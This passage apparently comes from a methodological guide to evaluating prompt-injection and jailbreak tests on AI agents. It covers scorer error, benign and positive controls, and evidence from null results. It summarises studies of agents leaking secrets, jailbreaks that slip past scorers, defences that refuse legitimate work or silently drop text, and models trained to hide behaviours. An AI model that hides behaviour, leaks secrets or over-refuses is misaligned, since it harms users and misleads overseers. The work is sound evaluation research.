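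Fisher's test treats the two arms as separate samples. When each attacked run has a partner that shares its task, a paired analysis can use that information. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents against prompt injection in a simulated web, compared 9,449 pairs of episodes with the same agent, task and random seed:

| | Attacked episode good | Attacked episode bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean episode good** | 48.9% | 29.1% |
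| **Clean episode bad** | 5.5% | 16.6% |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the attack does nothing, such a pair is equally likely to change for the better or for the worse. Here more than five times as many pairs changed for the worse under attack as for the better, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Subtracting the 5.5% that changed for the better from the 29.1% that changed for the worse gives the attack's net effect, 23.6 points, whether or not the paired runs are independent. Counting only the changes for the worse would have given 29.1%.

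These runs were not independent. If they had been, the overall failure rates in the table would imply changes for the worse in about 36% of pairs. The observed share is lower, probably because some tasks are hard and go badly with or without an attack. In 13.4% of the changes, the agent took the same actions in both episodes and only its final message differed.

Pairing can make significance harder to reach in small tests. With no leaks in the benign arm, five leaks under attack give a two-sided McNemar p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, so reaching the 5% level takes a sixth leak. If the runs in a pair have no more in common than any other two runs, Fisher's test is the more natural choice. Either way, the team should choose the test before seeing the data.

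A benign arm is most useful when agents often fail even without an attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of injections against shopping agents, ran 180 benign tasks for each combination of agent and model, with the same settings as the attacked runs. Both of its failure measures were higher under attack for every combination, one by 16 to 27 points. Without the benign runs, readers could not tell how much of the reported failure came from the agents' ordinary unreliability.

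### Correcting a zero for an imperfect scorer

Comparing the two arms removes errors that affect both equally. It does not correct for successes that the scorer misses, which are the more serious error for a null result.

Let s be the scorer's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it recognises, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If attacks truly succeed at rate p, real successes contribute sp to the recorded rate r and false alarms contribute f(1 − p):

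r = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that score other models' outputs. The correction requires a scorer that does better than guessing, so that s is larger than f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when s is close to f, the corrected estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

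The formula also fails for a null result if r is zero and f is not, because the estimated success rate is then negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes a negative estimate as meaningless in the equivalent medical case, but it can still be a useful warning. A scorer with a false-alarm rate of 12% would raise no alarms in 50 harmless runs in only about one test in 600. A team that gets this result should suspect that the 12% was measured on a different kind of output, or that the scorer never received the transcripts.

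The upper bound is easier to correct than the estimate. False alarms can only add to the recorded rate, so r is at least sp, and p is at most r/s. If the usual calculation gives an upper bound u on the recorded rate, then the upper bound on the true rate is

u/s

This correction is exact when f is zero and cautious otherwise. For 0 successes in 50 attempts and a scorer that recognises 70% of real successes, it raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 8.3%.

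Gao compared the three chat models mentioned earlier, and a classifier trained for scoring, with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 model responses. The false-alarm rates below follow from Gao's precision and recall figures, and the last column shows the mailbox result after the correction.

| Scorer | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Upper bound after 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 6.0% |
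| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 99% |

A zero from the weakest of these scorers rules out almost nothing. Its false-alarm rate is very low, so a benign control would not have alerted the team to a problem. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, and better wording might have made them more sensitive.

Gao also recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the scorer's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. This corrects for a scorer that records too many successes, but it cannot change a null result, where the reported rate is zero.

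The scorer's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the 70% came from a trial in which the scorer caught 14 of 20 known leaks. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the team can allow 2.5% each for the recorded rate and the sensitivity. The recorded rate could then be as high as 7.1% and the sensitivity as low as 46%, which gives an upper bound of 15.6%, almost three times the original 5.8%. With only 50 runs, it would be simpler for people to read every transcript.

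### How often attack scorers err

Published checks against human labels mostly find more false alarms than misses, but several of them could hardly have found misses.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spread over long conversations, drew 300 conversations at random from eight pairings of attacker and target. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On the 279 conversations left after exclusions, the study's scorer had an estimated false-alarm rate of about 12% and an estimated miss rate of about 15%. Two alternative scorers did considerably worse. The students' agreement before discussion was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so human labels are an imperfect standard too.

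*SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, had people label 100 execution records without seeing the scorer's verdicts. They disagreed with the scorer on four records, all of which the scorer had wrongly marked as successful attacks. The paper reports McNemar's test (p = 0.125) as showing no evidence of systematic disagreement. But with only four disagreements, p cannot fall below 0.125, so the test could not have detected a bias. The absence of misses is also a null result, and its strength depends on how many of the 100 records contained a real success. If 30 did, the scorer could still be missing up to 9.5% of successes.

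*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in 97 labelled responses, with five false alarms and no misses. It concludes that its results for defences are conservative, which is reasonable because the scorer overcounts successes. In one control condition, which randomly changed the model's internal activations, the scorer reported a 32.3% success rate, while human raters found a much lower rate.

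*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much lower accuracy for scorers. Four scorers performed close to chance on 2,746 responses, balanced between harmful and harmless. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on one set of responses, although Gao found it 90% accurate. Much of this gap probably comes from how the responses were selected. The study's annotators labelled only outputs that an initial scorer had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any scorer gets right. This makes the data a demanding test of false alarms, but they cannot be used to measure how many successes the initial scorer missed.

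The same limitation affects a much larger study of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests. A fast scorer steered the attacks and flagged apparent successes. Five models from five companies then re-judged every flagged response, and a success counted only if at least four of them agreed. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes were confirmed, depending on the target and the attack method, so in the worst case the first scorer's count was more than six times the confirmed count.

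Franco notes that the panel "filters precision, not recall", because it judged only responses that the first scorer had flagged. One-shot persuasion produced no confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 in three of the ten harm categories. The panel's review does not make those zeros more credible, since it could only have removed successes. People did not audit the panel's verdicts at scale, and the most lenient model on the panel confirmed 66.5% of the flagged responses while the strictest confirmed 20.0%.

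Requiring four votes out of five to count an attack as successful is cautious when the claim is that attacks work, but it makes a claim that they fail easier to support. On the two attack methods used on all three models, the attack success rate against Fable 5 was 2.72% under the four-vote rule and 4.45% if one vote was enough. A team that reports a null result should therefore also give the count under its most lenient criterion. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in their tests of text turned into pictures. Their strict criterion treats a money transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, so they add a relaxed count that includes attempts to carry out the harmful action.

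Reading only the start of a response can also cause successful jailbreaks to be scored as failures. In a small manual sample of unanimously confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content.

Sometimes a scoring model detects a problem, but the pipeline doesn't use its output in the final verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied ordinary quality control, with no attacker, for an agent that takes food orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the scoring model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass/fail check ignored the model's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The check's sensitivity to the defects was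 effectively zero, and no correction can recover a success rate from the results of such a check.

### When success rates can be compared

Using a benign control raises the general problem of how to compare two success rates fairly. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

A comparison of two jailbreak methods for a Llama 2 model fails the first condition. The method with a published success rate of 89% generated 392 responses to each request, and a model picked the most promising one for scoring. The method with a published rate of 31% generated only one response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

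If the attack arm counts a success whenever any of 50 responses leaks, the benign arm must also have 50 responses per case. An agent that leaks spontaneously in 2% of responses will leak at least once in 50 responses about 64% of the time. If the benign arm had only one response per case, an attack with no effect would appear to raise the leak rate from 2% to about 64%.

The second condition applies to both the requests and the scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering such requests is not a failure, so refusing them is not evidence of robustness.

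Using the same scorer on both systems can still mislead, because its error rates may differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. It follows that the scorer recognises 90% of successes on the first system, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and 76% on the second, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. They also cite a real case in which two scorers often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, though this error was rare with other models.

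Two results of zero successes can likewise imply different upper bounds on the true success rate. If a scorer detects 90% of successes on one model and 40% on another, a result of 0 in 50 attempts gives an upper bound of 6.5% for the first model and 14.5% for the second. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the scorer's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

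### Defences that stop legitimate work

The benign arm also detects over-blocking. A clean page is not always enough, because a defence may allow ordinary pages and still block legitimate requests that resemble attacks. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, therefore pairs each malicious action with a similar legitimate one. For example, it pairs deleting the records of the agent's own activity with deleting stale files from a cache.

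For that pair, the study gave two models an explicit security policy and ran 15 malicious and 15 benign trials on each. One model carried out none of the malicious deletions and 80% of the legitimate ones. The other refused every legitimate deletion and still carried out 53% of the malicious ones. Without benign trials, the test would have shown that the second model was unsafe, but not that the policy had made it useless for legitimate deletions. Because there were only 15 malicious trials, the upper bound on the first model's rate of malicious deletions is 18%.

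*CT0* (2026) reports a less extreme trade-off for a guard program that inspects an agent's tool use. The guard cut the number of successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, and the number of legitimate tasks completed from 23 to 13 of 32. If it had blocked attacks and legitimate work in equal proportion, about nine attacks would have succeeded. The guard therefore distinguished between them to some extent, but part of the security improvement may have come from the agent doing less.

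A model can also leave out part of a task that appears complete. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, point out that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by treating it as ordinary text or by dropping it. If the task is to translate customer reviews and one review contains an instruction, a faithful translation includes that instruction in the new language. An ordinary attack test scores a translation that silently omits it as equally secure.

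Researchers built 1,168 test cases in which a model's output differs depending on whether it follows, processes or drops the inserted text. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not follow the text, and fidelity is the share in which it did not drop the text. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B had 47.8% security and 96.5% fidelity. With SecAlign, which trains models to ignore injected instructions, security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%. The Defensive Tokens defence gave a smaller Llama model 98.1% security but only 46.3% fidelity. In 252 scenarios with tool-using agents, security ranged from 94% to 100% and fidelity from 32% to 73%.

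Defences with near-perfect security scores therefore behaved very differently. In 574 cases where an injection had controlled the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the model with SecAlign processed the text correctly in 54% and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. This loss seems avoidable. When Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing over dropping, fidelity on a held-out editing task rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 99%. They tried this on only one model. They also accept that dropping suspicious text may be right for an agent that makes payments, though it is wrong for a translation service.

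Some researchers calculate the attack success rate only over runs in which the agent completed the user's task, so that an inactive agent cannot lower the rate. In the mailbox test, if B had completed the user's request in only 5 of the 50 attacked runs, the upper bound based on those five would be 45%. But this calculation can discard successful attacks, because a hijacked agent may abandon the user's task. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting every run into one of four outcomes, according to whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and whether it completed the user's task. Only runs in which the attack failed and the task succeeded count as resistance. The study also excluded two tasks that the robots completed in 10% and 0% of runs without an attack, because failures on those tasks could not have been attributed to the injection.

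A single number can reflect both security and task completion. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the share of all user tasks that the agent completed while remaining secure. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, but it also scores zero on this measure.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that inactivity does not explain every low attack success rate. The researchers planted attacks in the reusable instructions and files that coding agents rely on. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the nine systems tested, 15.5%, and completed 40.0% of its tasks, close to the best result of 42.6%. Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 completed only 17.4% of its tasks, yet 33.5% of the attacks on it succeeded. In a matched comparison on 60 cases with another model, the agent completed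 50.0% of its tasks without an attack and 31.7% under attack, so runs under attack alone would have understated what it could do.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent step is to count only the requests that the model answered. In Franco's study, an attack that searches through many rewordings succeeded against 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. Among attempts that drew any reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from declining to reply. The adjusted rates are not directly comparable, because each model's own replies determined which requests were counted, and Fable 5 may have declined the ones most likely to cause trouble. Every request in the study was harmful, so not replying was acceptable. A benign arm would be needed to test whether Fable 5 declines legitimate requests as often.

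## Controlled experiments with a known-vulnerable target: could the attack have succeeded?

A benign control can reveal successes that the attack did not cause, but it cannot show whether the attack was too weak to cause any. To check that, the team needs a positive control, which is the same attack on a target known to be vulnerable. In the mailbox test, Model A is the obvious choice because the team developed its five wordings on it. If A forwards the file in, say, 45 of 50 runs in the same mailbox, then the email arrives, the forwarding tool works and the program recognises a leak. If A never forwards the file either, the 0 of 50 on Model B is almost no evidence about B.

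### How far a failed attack should move the odds

Suppose that B is either vulnerable or acceptable, and that an attack succeeds with probability q₁ on a vulnerable target and q₀ on an acceptable one. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is then (1 − q₁)ⁿ or (1 − q₀)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, a null result multiplies the odds that B is vulnerable by the ratio of the two:

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

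This is the likelihood ratio. A value of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a value near zero means it is strong evidence that B is acceptable.

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on vulnerable targets and 10% of the time on acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that B is vulnerable by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A team that started with even odds would lower its probability that B is vulnerable from 50% to 10% after one failure, and to about 1% after a second independent failure.

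Suppose a benchmark has 520 fixed prompts, each of which succeeds with probability 0.001 on a vulnerable target and 0.0005 on an acceptable one. If all 520 fail, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, which lowers the probability that the target is vulnerable from 50% to only 44%. Kaur works through both cases and calculates that such a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failure of the 90% attack.

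To judge how much evidence a failed attack provides, readers need the attack's success rate on acceptable targets as well as on vulnerable ones. If an attack with a high success rate on vulnerable targets also succeeds on 85% of acceptable targets, each failure multiplies the odds that the target is vulnerable by only two thirds, and five failures together provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the attack that separates the two kinds of target well.

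The 90% attack would probably be a campaign in which a skilled attacker tries something, studies the response and revises. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. An independent repeat means starting over with a different operator or random seed.

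### The rate below which no affordable benchmark helps

Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds under a fixed budget. For a benchmark meant to show safety, the relevant result is zero successful attacks, because that is the strongest evidence the benchmark can give that the target is acceptable.

The ceiling leads to a boundary. Let p be the success rate on a vulnerable target and rp the rate on an acceptable one, so that r = 0.5 means that "acceptable" is half the risk. Let N be the largest number of prompts anyone can afford, and τ the factor by which the null result has to multiply the odds. For small p, the lowest rate at which a clean benchmark can do this is about

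p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

On the largest affordable benchmark, with 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a perfect score at least halves the odds that the model is vulnerable only if a vulnerable model would fail at least about 1.4 times per 100,000 attempts. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is rarer than this, because the true rates for the most dangerous categories are disputed and largely unmeasured.

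The value of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense once the odds of vulnerability are at most 1/L. Someone who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 therefore needs a null result with a ratio of 0.01 or less. This takes 915 prompts if vulnerable models fail 1% of the time, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

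Using a more discriminating attack is a more efficient way to cross the boundary than adding prompts, as the 90% case shows. A scorer that also counts borderline responses can help because it raises the recorded failure rate, but the result then concerns a broader and milder kind of failure.

Kaur's other main result compares a clean benchmark with a single observed failure. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two are equally strong evidence when the rate on a vulnerable target is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence, and at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

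If a vulnerable model fails at a rate of 1%, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one would fail between two and three times. One failure is fewer than either would usually produce, so it is also evidence that the model is acceptable, though weaker evidence than no failures. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the model when the vulnerable model's rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence for the model than one failure is against it only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

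### What "acceptable" means

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. That makes sense for comparing two versions of a product, but it is less suitable for the mailbox team, which wants to know whether B follows injected instructions at all. The table shows how the odds of vulnerability change after 520 prompts if the acceptable rate is instead one hundredth of the elevated one.

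| Success rate on a vulnerable target | Half the risk: no successes | Half the risk: one success | One hundredth: no successes | One hundredth: one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 | × 0.006 | × 0.57 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 | × 0.08 | × 7.6 |
| 0.2% | × 0.59 | × 1.2 | × 0.36 | × 36 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.5 | × 0.60 | × 60 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.9 | × 0.95 | × 95 |

For rare failures, assuming a lower acceptable failure rate makes little difference to a clean result. Even if an acceptable model never fails, the boundary only falls by half, from 1.4 to 0.7 per 100,000, so Kaur's conclusion that benchmarks cannot certify very rare harms still holds. (With q₀ = 0, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of q₁ that makes it 0.05.) Raising the acceptable rate to 90% of the elevated risk has a much larger effect, increasing the boundary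 fivefold.

The weight of a single success depends far more than that of a clean result on how often acceptable models are assumed to fail. At a failure rate of 0.1%, one success multiplies the odds by 1.5 if acceptable models fail half as often, and by 60 if they fail a hundredth as often. The failure rate at which a clean result and a single success carry equal weight rises from 0.13% in the first case to about 0.45% in the second. Kaur's claim that a clean benchmark can outweigh an observed failure therefore depends partly on comparing two fairly similar models. One reproducible success refutes the claim that a model cannot produce some output at all, while a clean benchmark barely supports it.

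### Measuring q₁ instead of assuming it

The 90% figure in the example is an assumption, and real testers have to measure the rate. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability, which could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Without this rate, nobody can calculate how much evidence a null result provides.

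Suppose that an acceptable model in the mailbox test never forwards the file. If the attack works on A in only 2 of 50 runs, q₁ is about 4%, and 50 independent failures on B multiply the odds that B is vulnerable by 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13. If the attack works on A in 45 of 50 runs, q₁ is about 90%, and the same 50 failures multiply the odds by 0.1⁵⁰, a tiny number. If the team cautiously counts its five wordings as only five independent attempts, the multiplier is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. These figures assume that a vulnerable B would be about as easy to attack as A.

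The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which can only understate the evidence.

Scorer errors can also spoil the positive control. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven security testing, describes a test in which the scorer marked many responses as successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most attack tools detect about 90% of real successes but also wrongly flag about 30% of harmless responses. With such a scorer, an attack that does nothing would appear to work on the reference model in about 30% of runs. Testers should therefore read the transcripts of the positive control as well as those of the main test.

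### The same problem in clinical trials

When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have detected its effect. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one "assay sensitivity".

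A three-arm trial can demonstrate this by giving patients the new drug, a placebo or an established drug. If the established drug works better than the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could evidently detect a working drug. The mailbox test has the same structure when it includes attacks on A, benign runs of B and attacks on B.

Trials that aim to show that a drug does *not* cause a certain side effect are an even closer parallel. According to the FDA, interpreting such a result requires knowing that the trial would have detected the side effect if the drug had caused it. The trial should therefore ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

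The guidance also warns that researchers have less reason to run a careful trial when they hope to show no difference between treatments than when they hope to show one, because most mistakes hide differences. A developer that tests its own model likewise has less reason to be careful, since a lost email or an overlooked leak makes the model look better.

Instead of a control within the trial, the FDA sometimes accepts evidence that similar trials have regularly detected the effect, provided the new trial follows the same design and the researchers run it well. This does not work for conditions such as depression and anxiety, where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. It would not work well for attacks on language models either. The original *WASP* attacks had stopped working on recent models by 2026, so a success rate published for older models is a poor substitute for a control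 run in the team's own mailbox.

The analogy is imperfect because the positive control in an attack test runs the same attack on a different target, and A may not resemble B. A drug trial assigns similar patients at random to the established drug or the new one, so both are tested on the same population. The team could come closer to this design by running a different attack that it knows works on B. That would check the mailbox, the tools and the scorer, but not the strength of the attack that failed.

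A positive control also doesn't make up for a small sample. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of models that predict emotional responses to sound, got a null result for individual listeners even though its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. Similarly, 45 successes in 50 runs on A show that the mailbox test can detect a large weakness, but 50 runs on B would usually produce no successes if the true success rate were 1%.

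### Planting a weakness: the binarization test

Researchers can avoid much of the mismatch between A and B by building the vulnerable target out of the real one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. A defence for a classifier is supposed to ensure that no small alteration to a picture changes the category the classifier assigns. Testers check this with an attack that searches for such an alteration, and the defence looks good if the search fails.

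Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a readout, a final layer that turns those numbers into a category. The binarization test keeps the feature extractor, which normally contains most of the defence, and replaces the readout. For each picture, it works as follows:

1. The testers generate many slightly altered copies of the picture, usually 999, that lie well within the permitted amount of change. They also generate at least one copy at the very edge of what the rules permit.
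2. They pass all the copies and the original through the unchanged feature extractor.
3. They train a new readout with only two categories. It must put the original and the slightly altered copies in one category and the copy at the edge in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, the testers skip the picture.
4. The copy at the edge is now an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted change and receives a different answer from the original. The testers run the original attack on this new classifier and record whether it finds that example or any other.
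5. They also try random changes, using about as many guesses as the attack made queries to the model.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Because a solution exists for every picture, a low score means the attack is too weak, at least for this modified classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. The random search measures how difficult the task is. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score is not evidence that the attack is effective.

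Testers can make the planted weakness harder to find by training on more of the slightly altered copies, or easier to find by planting more copies at the edge. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if it never achieves a near-perfect score, or if it does so only on versions that random search also solves.

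The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test, which used 512 pictures for each defence. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with stronger attacks. The other two were new cases, and the test led to the discovery of a fault in each.

One of them, a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 4%. The original evaluation let some of the model's internal averages keep changing during the attack, which altered the model under test. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these averages and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20. The test score rose to 100%, and the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

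The other new case, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector, a separate program that rejects suspicious pictures. An attack must both change the classifier's answer and get past the detector. The basic test plants an adversarial example that the detector accepts. But the detector was built for a different classification task and may reject hardly anything in the modified task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test.

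Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector cannot aim for acceptance in one test and rejection in the other, so a sound attack must pass both. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' defence scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 99% to below 12%.

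The figure of eleven out of thirteen is some evidence of how often the test catches a flawed evaluation, since stronger attacks eventually broke all thirteen defences. It is not an estimate of how many published evaluations are flawed, because most of these defences were already known to fail.

The two flawed evaluations that passed the binarization test did so for different reasons. In one, the evaluators directed a sound attack away from the model's answer instead of the correct answer, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistake. The test cannot detect this error because its modified classifier is always right about the original picture. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, so the test was too easy to distinguish a strong attack from a weak one.

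An attack can fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks also scored below the pass mark, yet they broke the defences they were aimed at. A failed test is a reason to distrust an attack's null results, but not its successes.

Researchers have continued to use the test on image defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the original attack on that defence passed the test in only 60% of cases, and then developed a stronger attack that could handle the defence's built-in randomness.

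### Counterparts for language models

The thirteen defences in the binarization test appeared between 2018 and 2021 and protected image classifiers, for which the set of permitted changes has an exact mathematical definition. There is no comparable definition of the emails an attacker might write to B.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applied the idea to text. Two automated attacks had mostly failed to make the chat model Vicuna produce toxic language, with success rates between 0% and 8%. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers used GPT-2, a smaller and easier target. They tried up to a million short insertions in front of ordinary text and recorded which words the model produced next. They then chose a very rare outcome as the attacks' goal, knowing that at least one insertion produced it.

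The stronger attack solved 11.1% of these tasks and the weaker one 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as much text as the known solution, the attacks solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the model was robust. The same researchers also attacked a system that adds image input to Vicuna, and doctored pictures made it produce toxic text every time.

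The more recent *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures detection rates on language models with known weaknesses, although it tests audits and not attacks in the narrow sense. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses another model to generate many varied prompts.

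These are direct measurements of q₁, and they vary widely. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If the investigator never names a behaviour that a model lacks, one audit that fails to find the animal-welfare behaviour multiplies the odds that the model has it by 0.06. For deference, the factor is 0.73. The investigator makes ten guesses per audit, so some will probably be right by luck, which would make both null results weaker evidence than these factors suggest.

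The rates also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used a milder and a stronger method of training models not to confess. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared.

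Any positive control has a serious problem if its models are easier to audit than the real target. A team that measured q₁ on the easiest models would multiply the odds by 0.13 after a failed audit. If the real target were as hard to audit as some of the conversation-trained models, on which ordinary chat access succeeded about 34% of the time, the correct factor would be 0.66. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles one that arises by accident. The measured q₁ is also too high if the real target identifies the audit as a likely test and the control models do not.

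For attacks on agents, *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the attackers instead of the targets. Several companies and open-source projects offer automated services that attack an application and report what they find. When such a service finds nothing, its customer cannot tell whether the application is secure or the service is weak. *GreyZone* therefore provides 46 attack scenarios in 10 real applications, with a separate program in each that checks whether a violation occurred.

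Zhou and colleagues ran two initial case studies with the same service, Promptfoo, and the same general strategy of gradually escalating requests. Promptfoo failed to extract a password-like key from a coding agent in ten messages. It succeeded against a workplace assistant with its fifth message, which got one agent to obtain a confidential memo from another and post it to a group.

The successful attack on the assistant shows that the service can deliver a working attack through a real application. That success isn't a positive control for the coding agent, because the two tests differed in the model, the secret and the route to it. The binarization test also guarantees that a successful attack exists, whereas a scenario with a defined goal may have none. If a service fails on such a scenario, the result becomes informative once another attacker succeeds under the same rules.

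### Controls in tests of prompt injection

Rahman and Kim give several small examples of what a control adds to a test of prompt injection. In one, they tested a confidentiality policy that banned revealing the secret "in any form" and had already stopped their reworded attacks on GPT-4o. They tried three new wordings to see whether the protection extended to them, and none leaked the secret. But the same three also failed under the ordinary policy, which other wordings defeated easily. As Rahman and Kim acknowledge, the failure of these three attacks was therefore no evidence for the stronger policy.

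Checking whether the model can do what an attack requires can also help explain why the attack fails. When Rahman and Kim tested their guard on outgoing messages with encoded secrets, two of the encodings, a simple letter shift and one called base32, produced no leaks even without the guard. When asked openly to perform these encodings, GPT-4o managed the letter shift every time but base32 in none of ten attempts. The base32 attack was therefore beyond the model's ability, and a more capable model might carry it out. Inability doesn't explain why the letter shift attack failed, and Rahman and Kim attribute that failure to the attack's wording.

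Their most instructive control concerns SecAlign, the defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions. When they tested SecAlign as the model behind a tool-using agent, the reworded attacks leaked the secret in 32.5% of runs. An incorrect installation of the defence could have explained this, so they also tried a standard injection that SecAlign is designed to stop, which tells the model to print a fixed phrase. The undefended model obeyed in 20 of 20 runs and the defended one in 0 of 20.

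The 20 successes show that the injection could work and that the scorer could detect it. With 95% confidence, the injection's true success rate on the undefended model is at least 86%. That model is also an unusually good reference target because SecAlign is a further-trained version of it. The 0 of 20 result is therefore strong evidence that SecAlign stops this injection, and it makes an installation fault an unlikely explanation for the leaks.

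But a tester who stopped at this point would have had a null result with a perfect positive control, even though the defended model leaked secrets in about a third of runs once the attack changed. The control established that the testers could detect this particular failure, but not that the standard injection was the strongest available attack or that resistance to it would extend to others. Rahman and Kim add that SecAlign's developers trained it to handle text, not to guard a secret in an agent with tools. The leaks are therefore evidence that its protection did not carry over to that use, not that it fails at its intended task.

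## Transfer experiments: attacks that failed on a second model

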